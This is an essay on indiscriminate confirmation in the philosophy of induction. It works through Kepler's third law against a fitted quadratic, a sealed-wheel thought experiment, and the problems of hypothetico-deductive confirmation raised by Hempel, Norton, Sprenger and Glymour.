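# Indiscriminate confirmation: why a hypothesis that contradicts known laws can still fit the observations

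## What indiscriminate confirmation is

A rule for weighing evidence has the fault of indiscriminate confirmation if it treats observations as support for every hypothesis from which they follow, however odd the hypothesis. The phrase comes from John Norton's *A Little Survey of Induction* (2003), a review of philosophers' accounts of reasoning from evidence. The fault has consequences well outside philosophy because observations are easy to fit. Anyone can write as many formulas as they like that match every entry in a table of measurements, and where a law already covers the measurements, nearly all of those formulas contradict it.

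### Evidence, hypotheses and laws

A hypothesis is a statement, not yet known to be true or false, that someone proposes to judge by evidence. An observation report, usually written e, states particular facts that someone has observed, such as how long Venus takes to orbit the Sun. One statement entails another if the second cannot be false when the first is true. "All planets orbit the Sun" and "Mars is a planet" together entail "Mars orbits the Sun". This kind of reasoning is deduction, and its conclusions never go beyond what the premises contain.

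That limit is serious for science. Earman and Salmon, in a textbook chapter on confirmation, cite the extinction of the dinosaurs, which no human saw, and planets around distant stars. Scientists cannot learn about such things through observation and deduction alone, so they also need induction, which is any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises.

A deduction and an induction can differ by a single word. Norton's *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons. Someone checks each known planet, finds that it circles the Sun from west to east, and concludes that all known planets do. Older logic books call this a "perfect induction", but it is a deduction, because the conclusion only summarizes cases already checked. Without the word "known", the conclusion also covers planets that nobody has seen, so it could be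 wrong, and it is an induction in the modern sense.

Philosophers use "confirm" in a weaker sense than the everyday one. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it supports the hypothesis even slightly. A confirmed hypothesis may well be false, and two people can agree that evidence confirms a hypothesis that neither of them believes.

A law is a general statement that covers an unlimited range of cases. As the textbook chapter *Induction and Confirmation* explains, no finite number of observations can prove such a statement, but a single counterexample can disprove it. An established law is therefore a general statement supported by a large and varied body of evidence, though it is not certain and sometimes holds only as a good approximation. Scientists who accept a law add it to their background knowledge, k, which is everything they take as given when they judge a new hypothesis.

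### Three families of rules

Norton argues that virtually all accounts of induction grow from one of three ideas. The oldest family, inductive generalization, starts from the idea that an instance confirms the generalization. For example, some squirrels have bushy tails, so all squirrels do. Its reach is limited because the conclusion has to use the same vocabulary as the evidence. Bright spots in a telescope therefore cannot confirm anything about planets through inductive generalization alone. Probabilistic induction grew out of the seventeenth-century mathematics of games of chance. Its adherents treat belief as a matter of degree and require the degrees to obey a calculus, usually that of probability. Norton worries that a calculus for dice and cards may not suit questions in which chance plays no part. Indiscriminate confirmation arises in the third family, hypothetical induction.

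Its principle is that a hypothesis's ability to entail the evidence is a mark of its truth. It works in the opposite direction from generalization. Somebody first thinks of a hypothesis, by whatever means, and then derives from it what observers should find. The derivation usually needs auxiliary assumptions, which are extra premises that connect the hypothesis to the observation. If observers find the predicted result, it counts in favor of the hypothesis.

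The credit cannot amount to proof, since false statements have true consequences. "Mars is a lump of copper, and every lump of copper orbits the Sun" entails that Mars orbits the Sun, which is true even though both halves of the premise are false.

The classic example of indiscriminate confirmation comes from astronomy. Tradition has it that Plato asked his students to find combinations of perfect circular motions that would "save the phenomena", that is, reproduce what people see in the sky. For a long time this could be treated as a mathematical exercise. In the sixteenth century Copernicus showed that a moving Earth would also save the phenomena, and the question of what such success proves became urgent. Norton contrasts two answers in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. The Copernicans took the success as a sign that the Earth really moves. Osiander, who wrote a preface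 to Copernicus's book, held that it showed only how useful the hypothesis was for calculation.

Hypothetical induction has survived because scientists cannot do without something like it. In November 1915 Einstein deduced from his general theory of relativity a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had long puzzled astronomers. He could not have reached the theory by generalizing from instances, because it is stated in terms of curvature and tensors, while the astronomers had recorded positions in the sky. Norton counts the deduction among the most revered evidential successes of the twentieth century.

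The same freedom to reach far beyond the evidence also causes the problem. In Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system, planets move on small circles, called epicycles, which themselves move around larger circles. Norton observes that with enough well-chosen epicycles, an astronomer could make this system match the planets' apparent motions as well as Copernicus's does. One could then add crystalline spheres, each turned by an angel, and the match would be just as good. If matching the observations is all that matters, the observations also support the claim about angels. Norton also gives a compact version of this example, which joins an irrelevant claim to a successful hypothesis. He calls the weakness "profligacy" in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022).

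Hardly any philosopher defends the bare principle. Norton remarks that it has essentially never been accepted as a viable account of evidence because it is so indiscriminate, and he reads the literature on hypothetical induction as one long attempt to add the missing condition. A University of Pittsburgh course page with the same title, *A Little Survey of Induction* (2024), leaves the family's rule unfinished: the evidence confirms the hypothesis if the hypothesis and its auxiliaries entail the evidence "AND…". Proposals for the missing condition differ a good deal. Before judging them, it helps to see with real numbers how badly the rule works without one.

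### Three planets, two formulas

Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. The square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, its period, is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit. "Size" here means the semi-major axis, half the longest diameter of the planet's slightly oval path. With the Earth's orbit as the unit of size and the year as the unit of time, the constant of proportionality is 1, which gives the form in *Kepler's third law*, a page from UNLV, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. If a is the orbit size and T the period, T² = a³, or equivalently

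T = a^1.5.

This is an established law. It holds for all the planets and, with a different constant, for the moons of Jupiter, and it follows from Newton's law of gravitation. It is approximate because the exact relation includes a tiny correction for the planet's own mass.

Someone who has never heard of the law might have figures for just three planets. In UNLV's *Table* of the solar system, Venus has an orbit size of 0.723 and a period of 0.615 years, the Earth has 1 and 1, and Mars has 1.524 and 1.881. Kepler's formula, which multiplies the orbit size by its own square root, fits all three: 0.723 × 0.8503 = 0.615 for Venus, 1 × 1 = 1 for the Earth, and 1.524 × 1.2345 = 1.881 for Mars.

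The formula entails a period of 0.615 years for Venus only together with the auxiliary assumption that Venus's orbit size is 0.723. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements of where the planets appeared in the sky, and NASA's simplified reconstruction of how he might have derived periods and orbit sizes from them uses Copernicus's assumption that planets move at constant speed in circles. So even a plain-looking observation report may rest on some theory. The three pairs of numbers are taken as given here.

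The rival formula is a quadratic, T = p + qa + ra², with three numbers p, q and r still to choose. Each planet supplies one equation:

- Venus: p + 0.723q + 0.5227r = 0.615
- Earth: p + q + r = 1
- Mars: p + 1.524q + 2.3226r = 1.881

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.277q + 0.4773r = 0.385, and dividing by 0.277 gives q + 1.723r = 1.3899. Subtracting the second from the third and dividing by 0.524 gives q + 2.524r = 1.6813. The difference between these two results is 0.801r = 0.2914, so r = 0.364. Working backwards, q = 0.763 and p = −0.127. The formula is

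T = −0.127 + 0.763a + 0.364a².

It returns 0.615 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 1.881 for Mars. Judged by fit alone, it does exactly as well as Kepler's law. But the two formulas contradict each other, and their predictions for the other planets in UNLV's table show by how much. The predictions below use the unrounded values of p, q and r.

| Planet | Orbit size a | Observed period (years) | T = a^1.5 | Quadratic |
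|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.223 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 | 13.7 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 29.45 | 40.2 |
| Uranus | 19.191 | 84.02 | 84.07 | 148.5 |
| Neptune | 30.069 | 164.79 | 164.88 | 351.7 |

For Jupiter the quadratic gives −0.127 + 0.763 × 5.203 + 0.364 × 27.07, or 13.7 years, which is nearly two years too long. Neptune's predicted period is more than double the real one. Mercury's is about a week too short, and closer to the Sun, at an orbit size of roughly 0.155, the predicted period falls to zero. At a = 0.1 it is −0.047 years, or about −17 days. No planet orbits at that distance, so no observation in the table counts against this prediction. We reject it because we already know that an orbital period cannot be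 negative.

A quadratic was certain to match Venus, the Earth and Mars, because its three adjustable numbers can always be chosen to fit three planets at different distances. If Mars took five years to go round the Sun, or any other length of time, some quadratic would match that too. Kepler's formula has no adjustable numbers in these units, so it could easily have failed to match.

Nor is the quadratic the only intruder. Take Kepler's formula and add to it

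c × (a − 0.723) × (a − 1) × (a − 1.524),

where c is any number at all. The extra term is zero for Venus, the Earth and Mars, because in each case one of the brackets is zero, so every formula of this kind fits the three planets as well as Kepler's does. Elsewhere the term is not zero. With c = 0.1 Jupiter's period comes out at 18.8 years, with c = −0.1 at 4.9 years, and by choosing c suitably one can get any figure one likes. On the bare rule, then, three true observations support every possible answer to the question of how long Jupiter takes.

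New observations rule out particular rivals, but there are always others that fit. Data on Jupiter refute the quadratic, yet a polynomial with eight adjustable coefficients passes exactly through the data for all eight planets, whereas Kepler's law misses Neptune's tabulated period by about a tenth of a year. Judged by closeness of fit alone, the concocted polynomial would beat Kepler's law.

### Two uses of the phrase

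The phrase has since been used with a different meaning in research on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) studied whether such programs can infer general rules from particular facts. They took their standards for a good rule partly from Norton's survey. One is that a hypothesis should follow the laws of nature, and they use "indiscriminate confirmation" to mean failing to recognize that a rule contradicts reality. Their example is the hypothesis that the Sun circles an Earth at the centre of the universe, which accounts for sunrise and sunset.

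The paper's wording follows Norton's quite closely. Norton wrote that one could always concoct an odd hypothesis that saves the phenomena without having any warrant for it. Yang and colleagues write that one could always concoct an imaginary hypothesis that explains the observations but violates reality. The fault has changed from lacking warrant to being false. Norton objects to the relation between evidence and hypothesis, so his objection would stand even if the odd hypothesis happened to be true. Yang and colleagues object to the hypothesis itself, and the component of their system named after the fault checks a proposed rule without looking at the facts behind it.

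Law-violating hypotheses, which fit the observations in hand but contradict an established law, are one kind of undeserving hypothesis that the bare principle lets through. They are arguably the most important kind, because the mistake is plain. Anyone who knows Kepler's law can see that the quadratic gets credit it does not deserve, without waiting for a new planet. But checking hypotheses against known laws does not solve much of Norton's problem. Norton mentions Copernican astronomy joined to some of Copernicus's own neo-Platonic assertions about the Sun. The combination saves the phenomena as well as the astronomy does alone, and a check for conflicts with physics might find none, but the evidence would still give those assertions no support.

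The check is also unavailable where nobody yet knows the law. Someone who had the data for the three planets but didn't know the third law could not check the quadratic against it, and their ignorance would not be an error of reasoning. The bare principle would be just as faulty, since it would still rank the two formulas equally. Learning or remembering a law is enough to correct someone who missed a conflict with it, but someone who relies on fit alone needs a different rule.

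People can also apply this check too confidently, because when they ask whether a hypothesis contradicts reality, they compare it with their current beliefs about reality. In the sixteenth century, nearly everybody took for granted that the Earth was at the centre. An astronomer who rejected every hypothesis that conflicted with accepted belief would have rejected Copernicus's moving Earth and kept Ptolemy's system.

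## How a hypothesis can fit the facts and still contradict a law

A hypothesis can contradict a law that is supported by a large body of evidence and still fit the observations. Two general statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and disagreement over a single case is enough for that. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1945) pointed out that two formulas linking x and y are incompatible if they assign different values of y to even one value of x. An observation report covers a limited number of cases with limited precision, so the law and the hypothesis may differ only in a case that the report leaves out, or by an amount too small to measure. Alternatively, the evidence for the law may come from other observations, which the person judging the hypothesis may have left aside.

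### Where nobody has looked

The quadratic built from the figures for Venus, the Earth and Mars agrees with Kepler's formula at exactly three orbit sizes. If s is the square root of the orbit size a, setting the two formulas equal gives a fourth-degree equation in s, which has at most four solutions. Three of them belong to the three planets, and the fourth is negative (about −0.33), so it is not the square root of any orbit size. The formulas therefore contradict each other if we read them as claims about any orbit a planet might have. If they covered only the planets that exist, they would be compatible in a solar system that had just these three.

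How much the quadratic conflicts with Kepler's formula depends on the size of the orbit. For an orbit of 1.3 units, Kepler's formula gives 1.482 years and the quadratic gives 1.480, and the two differ by less than a day everywhere between Venus and Mars. At 2 units the gap is about nine and a half days, and at 5 units it is more than a year and a half. If an astronomer had found a fourth planet between the Earth and Mars and timed its orbit to the nearest week, the discovery would not have helped decide between the formulas.

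Earman and Salmon illustrate the same difficulty with Boyle's law, under which a gas at constant temperature has a volume inversely proportional to its pressure. A sample of gas fills one cubic foot at a pressure of one atmosphere and half a cubic foot at two. Boyle's law fits both measurements, but so does a straight line, V = 1.5 − 0.5P. At three atmospheres, Boyle's law gives a third of a cubic foot, while the straight line gives zero, which would mean the gas had vanished.

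### The sealed wheel

A sealed box has a small window, and behind the window is a wheel. Someone looks in once a day for thirty days and each time records that the wheel is turning. One hypothesis is that the wheel creates energy, and another is that the box contains a hidden power source. Either hypothesis, together with the assumption that the energy keeps the wheel moving, entails all thirty entries. But a wheel that creates energy would violate the conservation of energy, the law that nothing creates or destroys energy. The hidden source could be small. If friction drains a hundredth of a watt from the wheel, thirty days of turning use about 26 kilojoules, roughly what two or three AA batteries hold.

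Another month of watching at the window would hardly help. Both hypotheses predict a thirty-first entry, and a three-hundredth too if the hidden source is big enough, whereas one good observation of Jupiter rules out the quadratic. The notebook is not evidence for or against the conservation of energy, because nobody recorded how much energy was in the box at the start or how much went in later. The evidence for the law comes from measurements of engines, chemical reactions, falling weights and many other things, made independently of this wheel.

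A defender of the energy-creating wheel might object, with some justification, that the only evidence for the hidden power source is the turning wheel. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Karl Popper (1996) imagines someone who explains a rough sea by saying that Neptune is angry and, when asked for evidence, points to the rough sea. Popper calls such explanations ad hoc and asks for further consequences that people can test independently. The hidden power source does have such consequences. Whoever opens the box should find a battery, a spring or a cable, and the wheel should eventually stop. The energy-creating hypothesis is testable too, since if it is true the search should find nothing. Until somebody opens the box, the evidence for the law is the reason to prefer the hidden power source.

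### Too small to measure

Kepler's third law leaves the planets' masses out. In Newton's theory of gravitation a planet pulls on the Sun as well as the Sun on the planet, and the exact relation for a planet alone with the Sun is

T² = a³/(1 + m),

where m is the planet's mass divided by the Sun's. (The year here is, strictly, the period of a body of negligible mass at the Earth's distance.) Jupiter's mass is about 1/1047 of the Sun's, so 1 + m is 1.000955 and its square root is 1.000477. Kepler's formula gives Jupiter a period of about 4,335 days. Dividing by 1.000477 makes it about two days shorter. For the three planets in the example the difference is absurdly small: 24 seconds for Venus, 47 for the Earth and 10 for Mars.

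The two-day difference is hard to detect, even though Jupiter has gone round the Sun many times in recorded history, because Kepler's law connects the period with the size of the orbit, and the size is hard to measure. An error of 0.03 per cent in the size, 5.2013 units in place of 5.203, shifts the period that Kepler's law gives by the same two days. The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in 1906 that anyone who defends Newton's theory must first show that its orbits are too close to Kepler's for Kepler and his contemporaries to have noticed the difference. The proof depends on the Sun being much heavier than any planet.

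Galileo's law of falling bodies also fitted the observations of its time but contradicts Newton's theory. Under Galileo's law, a body that falls without air resistance has constant acceleration, while under Newton's theory the acceleration grows as the body gets closer to the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of 100 metres it grows by about three parts in 100,000, which no one in Galileo's time could have detected. But at a height of 400 kilometres, the acceleration is 11 per cent lower than at the ground.

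### What "known law" means

Hempel and Duhem described the relation between Newton's theory and these older laws in ways that cannot both be right. In 1945 Hempel called Galileo's law "essentially a substitution instance" of Newton's. Newton's law covers the force between any two bodies. On this description, Galileo's law follows when the two bodies are the Earth and an object near its surface, much as "Mars orbits the Sun" follows from "all planets orbit the Sun". Hempel added in a footnote that the derivation needs further hypotheses, including the laws of motion. He was explaining why scientists count experiments on falling bodies in favour of Newton's theory, which covers far more than those experiments do. If his description is correct, Newton's theory cannot contradict Galileo's law, because a consistent theory never contradicts its own consequences.

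Duhem argued that Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws. If we describe all motion relative to the Sun, Kepler's laws imply a force on each planet directed towards the Sun, and no force on the Sun. Newton's principle that any two bodies attract each other gives different forces in the same frame. So if Newton's theory is correct, Duhem concluded, "Kepler's laws are necessarily false". Popper agreed, and added that Newton cannot have derived his theory from Kepler's and Galileo's laws, because no inference, deductive or inductive, can lead from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts them. Deriving those laws from Newton's theory also requires a false premise. Under Galileo's law, for example, a thrown stone follows a parabola, while in Newton's theory its path is part of a very long ellipse. To get the parabola, one must assume that the Earth's radius is infinite.

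Duhem and Popper are right about the exact laws, and Hempel came to agree. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), he cites Duhem and grants that Newton's theory is strictly incompatible with both older laws. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he sets out what remains of the earlier view. Newton's theory entails a law of falling bodies in which acceleration varies inversely with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. Together with the Earth's mass and radius, this law implies that Galileo's law holds very nearly for short falls close to the ground. This also explains why Galileo's law passed its tests, which had involved only short falls.

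"Kepler's third law" can therefore mean at least two things. In the exact version, every planet's period equals a^1.5. In the approximate version, the period of every planet from Mercury to Neptune is within some margin of a^1.5, say 0.2 per cent. Newton's theory contradicts the exact version but agrees with the approximate one, because its correction for Jupiter is only 0.05 per cent. The quadratic contradicts both, because its period for Jupiter is 15 per cent too long.

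Someone who says that a hypothesis contradicts a known law should therefore state the range and the margin within which the law is known to hold. Without them, the same objection would have counted against Newton's theory. The range matters as much as the margin, because from Venus to Mars the quadratic also stays within a fifth of one per cent of Kepler's formula. If a person's evidence for the law covers only that stretch, the quadratic contradicts nothing that person knows. Also, if the background knowledge k includes both Kepler's exact law and Newton's theory, along with the planets' unequal masses, then k is contradictory, and a contradiction entails every statement.

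Popper would probably object that a law with a range and a margin is hardly a law. He distinguishes scientific theories from computation rules such as a navigator's tables. We expect the tables to fail somewhere and keep using them where they work, but a theory is a claim about the whole world, so one real failure anywhere is reason enough to look for a better one. This seems right about what scientists hope for, and they are free to conjecture that a law is exact. But only the restricted statement has enough evidence behind it to count against a rival. Newton was similarly cautious about gravitation. Smith notes in *Closing the Loop* that Newton expressly left the theory open to revision because it rested on inductive generalization.

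Planets also pull on one another, so in Newton's theory no planet keeps exactly to the orbit that Kepler's laws assign to it. Astronomers calculated these deviations and compared them with observations from increasingly precise instruments. Duhem found the real support for Newton's theory in this comparison, although it concerned departures from the laws that were supposed to have proved the theory.

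### Contradictions that need help

"The wheel creates energy" directly contradicts the conservation of energy, because the two cannot both be true under any circumstances. "The wheel has turned for thirty days with no power source in the box" contradicts the law only if we also assume that the wheel loses energy to friction, that it started with too little energy to last a month, and that no energy reaches it from outside, for example as sunlight through the window. A heavy wheel on very good bearings could turn for a month without a power source and without violating the law.

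Even the standard examples of a hypothesis contradicting a law depend on a further assumption. Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's third law only because the planets have different masses. Popper notes that the conflict would disappear if the masses were all equal, or negligible compared with the Sun's. Leaving this assumption out does little harm, because nobody doubts that Jupiter is heavier than Mars. Similarly, observations can refute some hypotheses directly and others only with added assumptions. Kepler's first law is that planets move in ellipses, and Gillies points out that enough observed positions off the ellipse refute it directly. Newton's first law of motion cannot be refuted this way, because even his three laws of motion and law of gravity together have no observable consequences without further assumptions.

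If a contradiction depends on an auxiliary assumption, people who accept the law can give up either the hypothesis or the assumption, and logic does not determine which. Duhem held that this is the normal situation in physics, where an experiment always tests a whole group of hypotheses. A physicist whose theory has gone wrong cannot test each hypothesis separately, much as a doctor cannot dissect a patient and has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms of the whole body. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune.

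### The requirement of total evidence

Anyone who concludes from thirty notebook entries that the wheel creates energy is ignoring much of what they know. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated a rule against this, the requirement of total evidence, under which anyone applying inductive logic must base the degree of confirmation on all the evidence available. Hempel explains that an investigator who considers only part of the evidence may judge a hypothesis much too favourably or much too harshly, and that it is not rational to rely on evidence one knows to be "selectively biased". The investigator may leave out evidence that makes no difference to the hypothesis. Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, suggests that people already talk in accordance with the rule. A juror who calls the defendant very probably innocent means that this is very probable given everything presented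 at the trial and the juror's relevant general knowledge.

The requirement of total evidence is hard to follow literally. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, observes that people forecast the weather, climb stairs and catch balls without listing their evidence. He also distrusts the requirement because deductive logic has nothing like it. Hempel answers that deduction meets the requirement automatically, since adding premises never undoes a valid deduction. McLaughlin, in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, objects that it would be quite unreasonable to conduct an inquiry so as to satisfy the requirement, and proposes that a rational inquirer look for the optimal amount of evidence instead.

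Established laws make it much easier to take all the evidence into account. Nobody who hears about the wheel has to work through the history of measurements of heat and work, because the law of conservation of energy summarizes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* gives a basic definition of hypothetico-deductive confirmation that requires a hypothesis to be consistent with background knowledge, k. If k includes the conservation of energy, the notebook does not support the hypothesis that the wheel creates energy, even though the hypothesis entails every entry. If k leaves out the law, the notebook does support it. The definition does not specify what belongs in k, but the requirement of total evidence does, at least for people who know the law.

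If someone in 1620 had written down Newton's correction to Kepler's formula, T² = a³/(1 + m), with a good guess at Jupiter's mass, it would have fitted all the evidence then available about as well as Kepler's formula did. Nobody could have used that evidence to choose between them without waiting for better instruments.

The requirement of total evidence also does little about hypotheses that disagree only where nobody has looked. It rules out the quadratic, because the total evidence includes Jupiter. But Kepler's formula with an extra term that is zero at every measured orbit size still fits all the planets. Other evidence, such as the tides and falling bodies, supports Newton's theory and so seems to count against the extra term. However, Newton's theory can be altered in the same way, so that the force of gravity differs from Newton's only at distances no one has tested. The original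 and altered theories then both fit the total evidence, though they contradict each other.

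## Fitting the observations as a test of truth

Philosophers who treat fit as a mark of truth have formalized the idea as hypothetico-deductive (HD) confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it for a hypothesis h, an observation report e and background knowledge k, where h and k are consistent with each other. The report e confirms h relative to k if h and k together entail e but k alone does not. It disconfirms h relative to k if h and k together entail that e is false but k alone does not. Otherwise e is neutral.

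Let h be Kepler's third law in its exact form, "every planet's period is a^1.5 years". Let k be "Mars is a planet with an orbit size of 1.524", and let e be "Mars's period, to three decimal places, is 1.881 years". k is consistent with h, the two together entail e, and k alone entails nothing about periods, so e confirms Kepler's law relative to k. If h is the quadratic instead, the same conditions hold, so e confirms the quadratic too. The definition doesn't include degrees of confirmation, so we can't use it to rank one formula above the other.

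In a real test, k is much longer. Earman and Salmon note that deriving the volume of a compressed gas from Boyle's law requires the starting volume and pressure, the new pressure, a constant temperature, and the assumptions that the thermometer and pressure gauge are reliable.

Because k alone must not entail e, a hypothesis gets no credit for what people could have worked out without it. If k already included a table of the planets' periods, Mars's period would confirm neither formula.

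### Where the known law comes in

The definition takes known laws into account through its consistency clause, which requires h and k to be jointly consistent. Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, explains this to mean that the hypothesis "must not contradict what we already know". Suppose that k includes Kepler's law and the statement that Jupiter is a planet with an orbit size of 5.203. The quadratic then contradicts k, because it gives Jupiter a period of 13.7 years and Kepler's law gives 11.87. Jupiter's distance has to be in k because the two formulas agree about Venus, the Earth and Mars, but nobody needs to have measured Jupiter's period.

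Sprenger makes joint consistency a condition of confirmation, so Mars's period does not confirm the quadratic relative to this k. The encyclopedia's version applies only where h and k are consistent, so here it does not classify the evidence even as neutral. The quadratic gets no support under either version. Leaving the law out of k restores the support, as with the sealed wheel.

The clause is necessary because a contradiction entails every statement. Without it, a hypothesis h that contradicted k would, together with k, entail any e. Let e be "it rained in Oslo yesterday". Kepler's law and Jupiter's distance entail that Jupiter's period is about 11.87 years, and therefore that either the period is about 11.87 years or it rained in Oslo yesterday. The quadratic entails that the period is 13.7 years, which rules out 11.87, so it must have rained. Rain in Oslo would therefore confirm the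 quadratic, and by the same reasoning so would a dry day. Any hypothesis that contradicted k would get support from every statement that k did not already entail, while a hypothesis consistent with k would get support only from statements it helped to entail.

The clause is therefore necessary, but putting Kepler's exact law in k creates a problem. The law and the size of Mars's orbit together entail Mars's period, so relative to a k that includes both, the period cannot confirm any hypothesis, including the quadratic and Newton's theory of gravitation. The approximate law reduces this problem. If k instead includes the claim that every planet's period lies within 0.2 per cent of a^1.5, it places Mars's period between 1.877 and 1.885 years. A report of 1.881 is more precise than that, so it can still confirm Newton's theory, which is consistent with the approximate law.

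The same period for Mars can confirm the quadratic, fail to confirm it because of a contradiction, or fail to confirm anything, depending on what is in k. The requirement of total evidence does not quite settle what belongs in k, because anyone who follows it literally includes e itself, and then e confirms nothing. Whoever applies the definition must first remove e from k and decide whether to also remove the beliefs they hold only because of e.

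### Idle additions

Norton calls one simple example of indiscriminate confirmation frivolous conjunction. If h entails e, then "h and X" also entails e, whatever X is, because adding a premise never undoes a deduction. Let X be "Sirius has seven small planets that nobody has seen". Kepler's law and k entail Mars's period, so they still entail it when X is added. As long as X is consistent with the rest, Mars's period confirms the hypothesis that Kepler's law holds and Sirius has seven small planets.

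Philosophers usually pick a sillier X. Sprenger's example uses Thomas Young's double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two slits makes a pattern of bright and dark bands, as waves would. On the HD definition, the bands confirm the hypothesis that light is an electromagnetic wave and the Earth is a disc. In another article, *Confirmation and Induction*, Sprenger adds to the wave theory the claim that Sirius is a giant light bulb. Strictly, neither example works if k includes everything we know, because we know that the Earth is not a disc and Sirius is not a bulb, so the consistency clause excludes both hypotheses. If k includes the conservation of energy, the clause also excludes "Kepler's law holds and the sealed wheel creates energy". It does not exclude merely unfounded additions, such as the unseen planets of Sirius, because nothing we know contradicts them.

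One response, which the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Theo Kuipers, is to accept this result. Mars's period does not confirm X alone, since X by itself does not help to entail it, so we can say that the conjunction gets its support only through the half about Kepler's law. That is reasonable, but it makes support for a conjunction almost useless to a person who wants to know which of a theory's claims to take more seriously.

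Irrelevant additions can also be made to the evidence. If h and k entail e, they also entail "e or e′", for any e′. Sprenger notes that the wave theory of light is then confirmed by the statement that either the bands appeared or the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The quadratic can be confirmed in this way even though its prediction about Jupiter is wrong. Together with Jupiter's distance, it entails that Jupiter's period is 13.7 years, and therefore that either Jupiter's period is 13.7 years or the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The tower is in Paris, so the "either–or" statement is true, and it confirms the quadratic relative to a k that omits Jupiter's period and the location of the tower. Reporting the period itself would disconfirm the quadratic, but the definition does not require anyone to report it.

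### From a raven to Hooke's law

HD confirmation supports too many hypotheses and too few predictions. In the encyclopedia's example, a million white swans confirm "all swans are white" but not "the next swan will be white", because a claim about the next swan entails nothing about the earlier ones. Similarly, the periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars confirm Kepler's law but neither confirm nor disconfirm its prediction for Jupiter. This is awkward because people want laws largely for their predictions.

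The natural remedy is to let support pass from a hypothesis to whatever follows from it. Hempel adopted this rule in 1945 as the consequence condition, under which a report that confirms some hypotheses also confirms every consequence of them. He also adopted an entailment condition, under which a report confirms anything it entails. A third rule, the converse consequence condition, says that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. All three look harmless, and scientists seem to follow the third when they count observations that confirm Kepler's laws in favour of Newton's theory.

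Hempel showed that the three conditions together let any observation report confirm any hypothesis. For example, the report "a is a raven", where a is a particular bird, would confirm Hooke's law, under which the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it.

1. The report entails "a is a raven", so it confirms that statement, by the entailment condition.
2. "A is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" is a stronger statement that entails "a is a raven". So the report confirms it too, by the converse consequence condition.
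3. Hooke's law follows from that stronger statement. So the report confirms Hooke's law, by the consequence condition.

The argument does not depend on ravens or springs, so any report would confirm any hypothesis. Hempel rejected the converse consequence condition and based a different definition of confirmation on the entailment and consequence conditions.

The derivation does not apply to plain HD confirmation, which satisfies only the converse condition, and only for stronger hypotheses consistent with k. It violates the consequence condition, as the swan example shows, and also the entailment condition. Seeing a black swan proves that black swans exist, but "black swans exist" does not entail that this bird is a black swan, so the sighting is neutral on the HD definition.

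But adding the consequence condition alone does not solve the problem with predictions. Gemes (2005), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, gives a short proof. For any e and h, "h and e" entails e, so e confirms "h and e". Since h is a consequence of "h and e", e also confirms h. Let e be Mars's period and h the claim that Jupiter's period is 500 years. Mars's period confirms "Mars's period is 1.881 years and Jupiter's is 500", and so confirms 500 years for Jupiter. Adding the condition therefore takes the three planets from supporting no period for Jupiter to supporting every period that k leaves open.

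Hempel had another objection to defining confirmation as successful prediction. Many predictions start from a claim such as "this piece of iron is a magnet", which implies that it would attract any other piece of iron. No finite set of trial results entails this. Scientists accept the claim because a few trials have confirmed it, so the definition presupposes confirmation, the notion it is meant to explain. In the modern version, the claim about the magnet is part of the background knowledge k, and the question becomes how it came to be accepted there.

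### Background made to order

Since h may need help from k to entail anything observable, someone can try choosing k to suit h. The encyclopedia gives an underdetermination theorem: for any h and e that are consistent with each other, and neither logically true nor logically false, there is some k relative to which e confirms h. The proof uses k = "if h, then e". This k entails e when combined with h, but not on its own, because it is also true when h and e are both false. The proof therefore also requires that h and e can be false together, as ordinary hypotheses and reports can. For example, yesterday's rain in Oslo confirms the quadratic relative to "if the quadratic is true, then it rained in Oslo yesterday", this time without any contradiction.

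Clark Glymour, the philosopher who in 1980 called hypothetico-deductivism "hopeless", argued that anyone may include a conditional like "if h, then e" in their background knowledge, k. Suppose we have seen the rain and believe e. Then "if h, then e" follows from what we believe, whatever h is, because in ordinary logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. So we may add it to k, and relative to that k, e confirms h. Every true report then confirms every hypothesis compatible with it.

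Sprenger answers that Glymour counts the evidence twice, because we infer the conditional from e and then use it to judge how e bears on h. This seems right, but it adds to the definition a ban on background knowledge inferred from e, and the ban applies to laws as well as to contrived conditionals. If a person's only grounds for Kepler's law are the periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars, they may not include the law in k to exclude the quadratic when they judge the law and the quadratic by those periods. They may do so if they also know the law from Jupiter's moons or from Newton's theory.

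The ban also does not restrict k enough. Gemes discusses a supposed counterexample from a 2004 article by Suck-Jung Park, in which k is "if Lassie is a mammal, then Lassie II suckles" and the report that Lassie II suckles is meant to confirm that Lassie is a mammal. Gemes replies that the report seems to confirm this only because readers assume that Lassie is the parent of Lassie II. Gemes's brother has a puppy, Bronte, that suckles, so "if c is a mammal, then Bronte suckles" is true of any animal c. If such conditionals were enough, Bronte's suckling would be evidence that any unidentified animal was a mammal. The example becomes convincing once k includes the general statement that the offspring of mammals suckle and the statement that Lassie is the parent. Gemes adds that in real cases the background linking hypothesis and evidence is always general.

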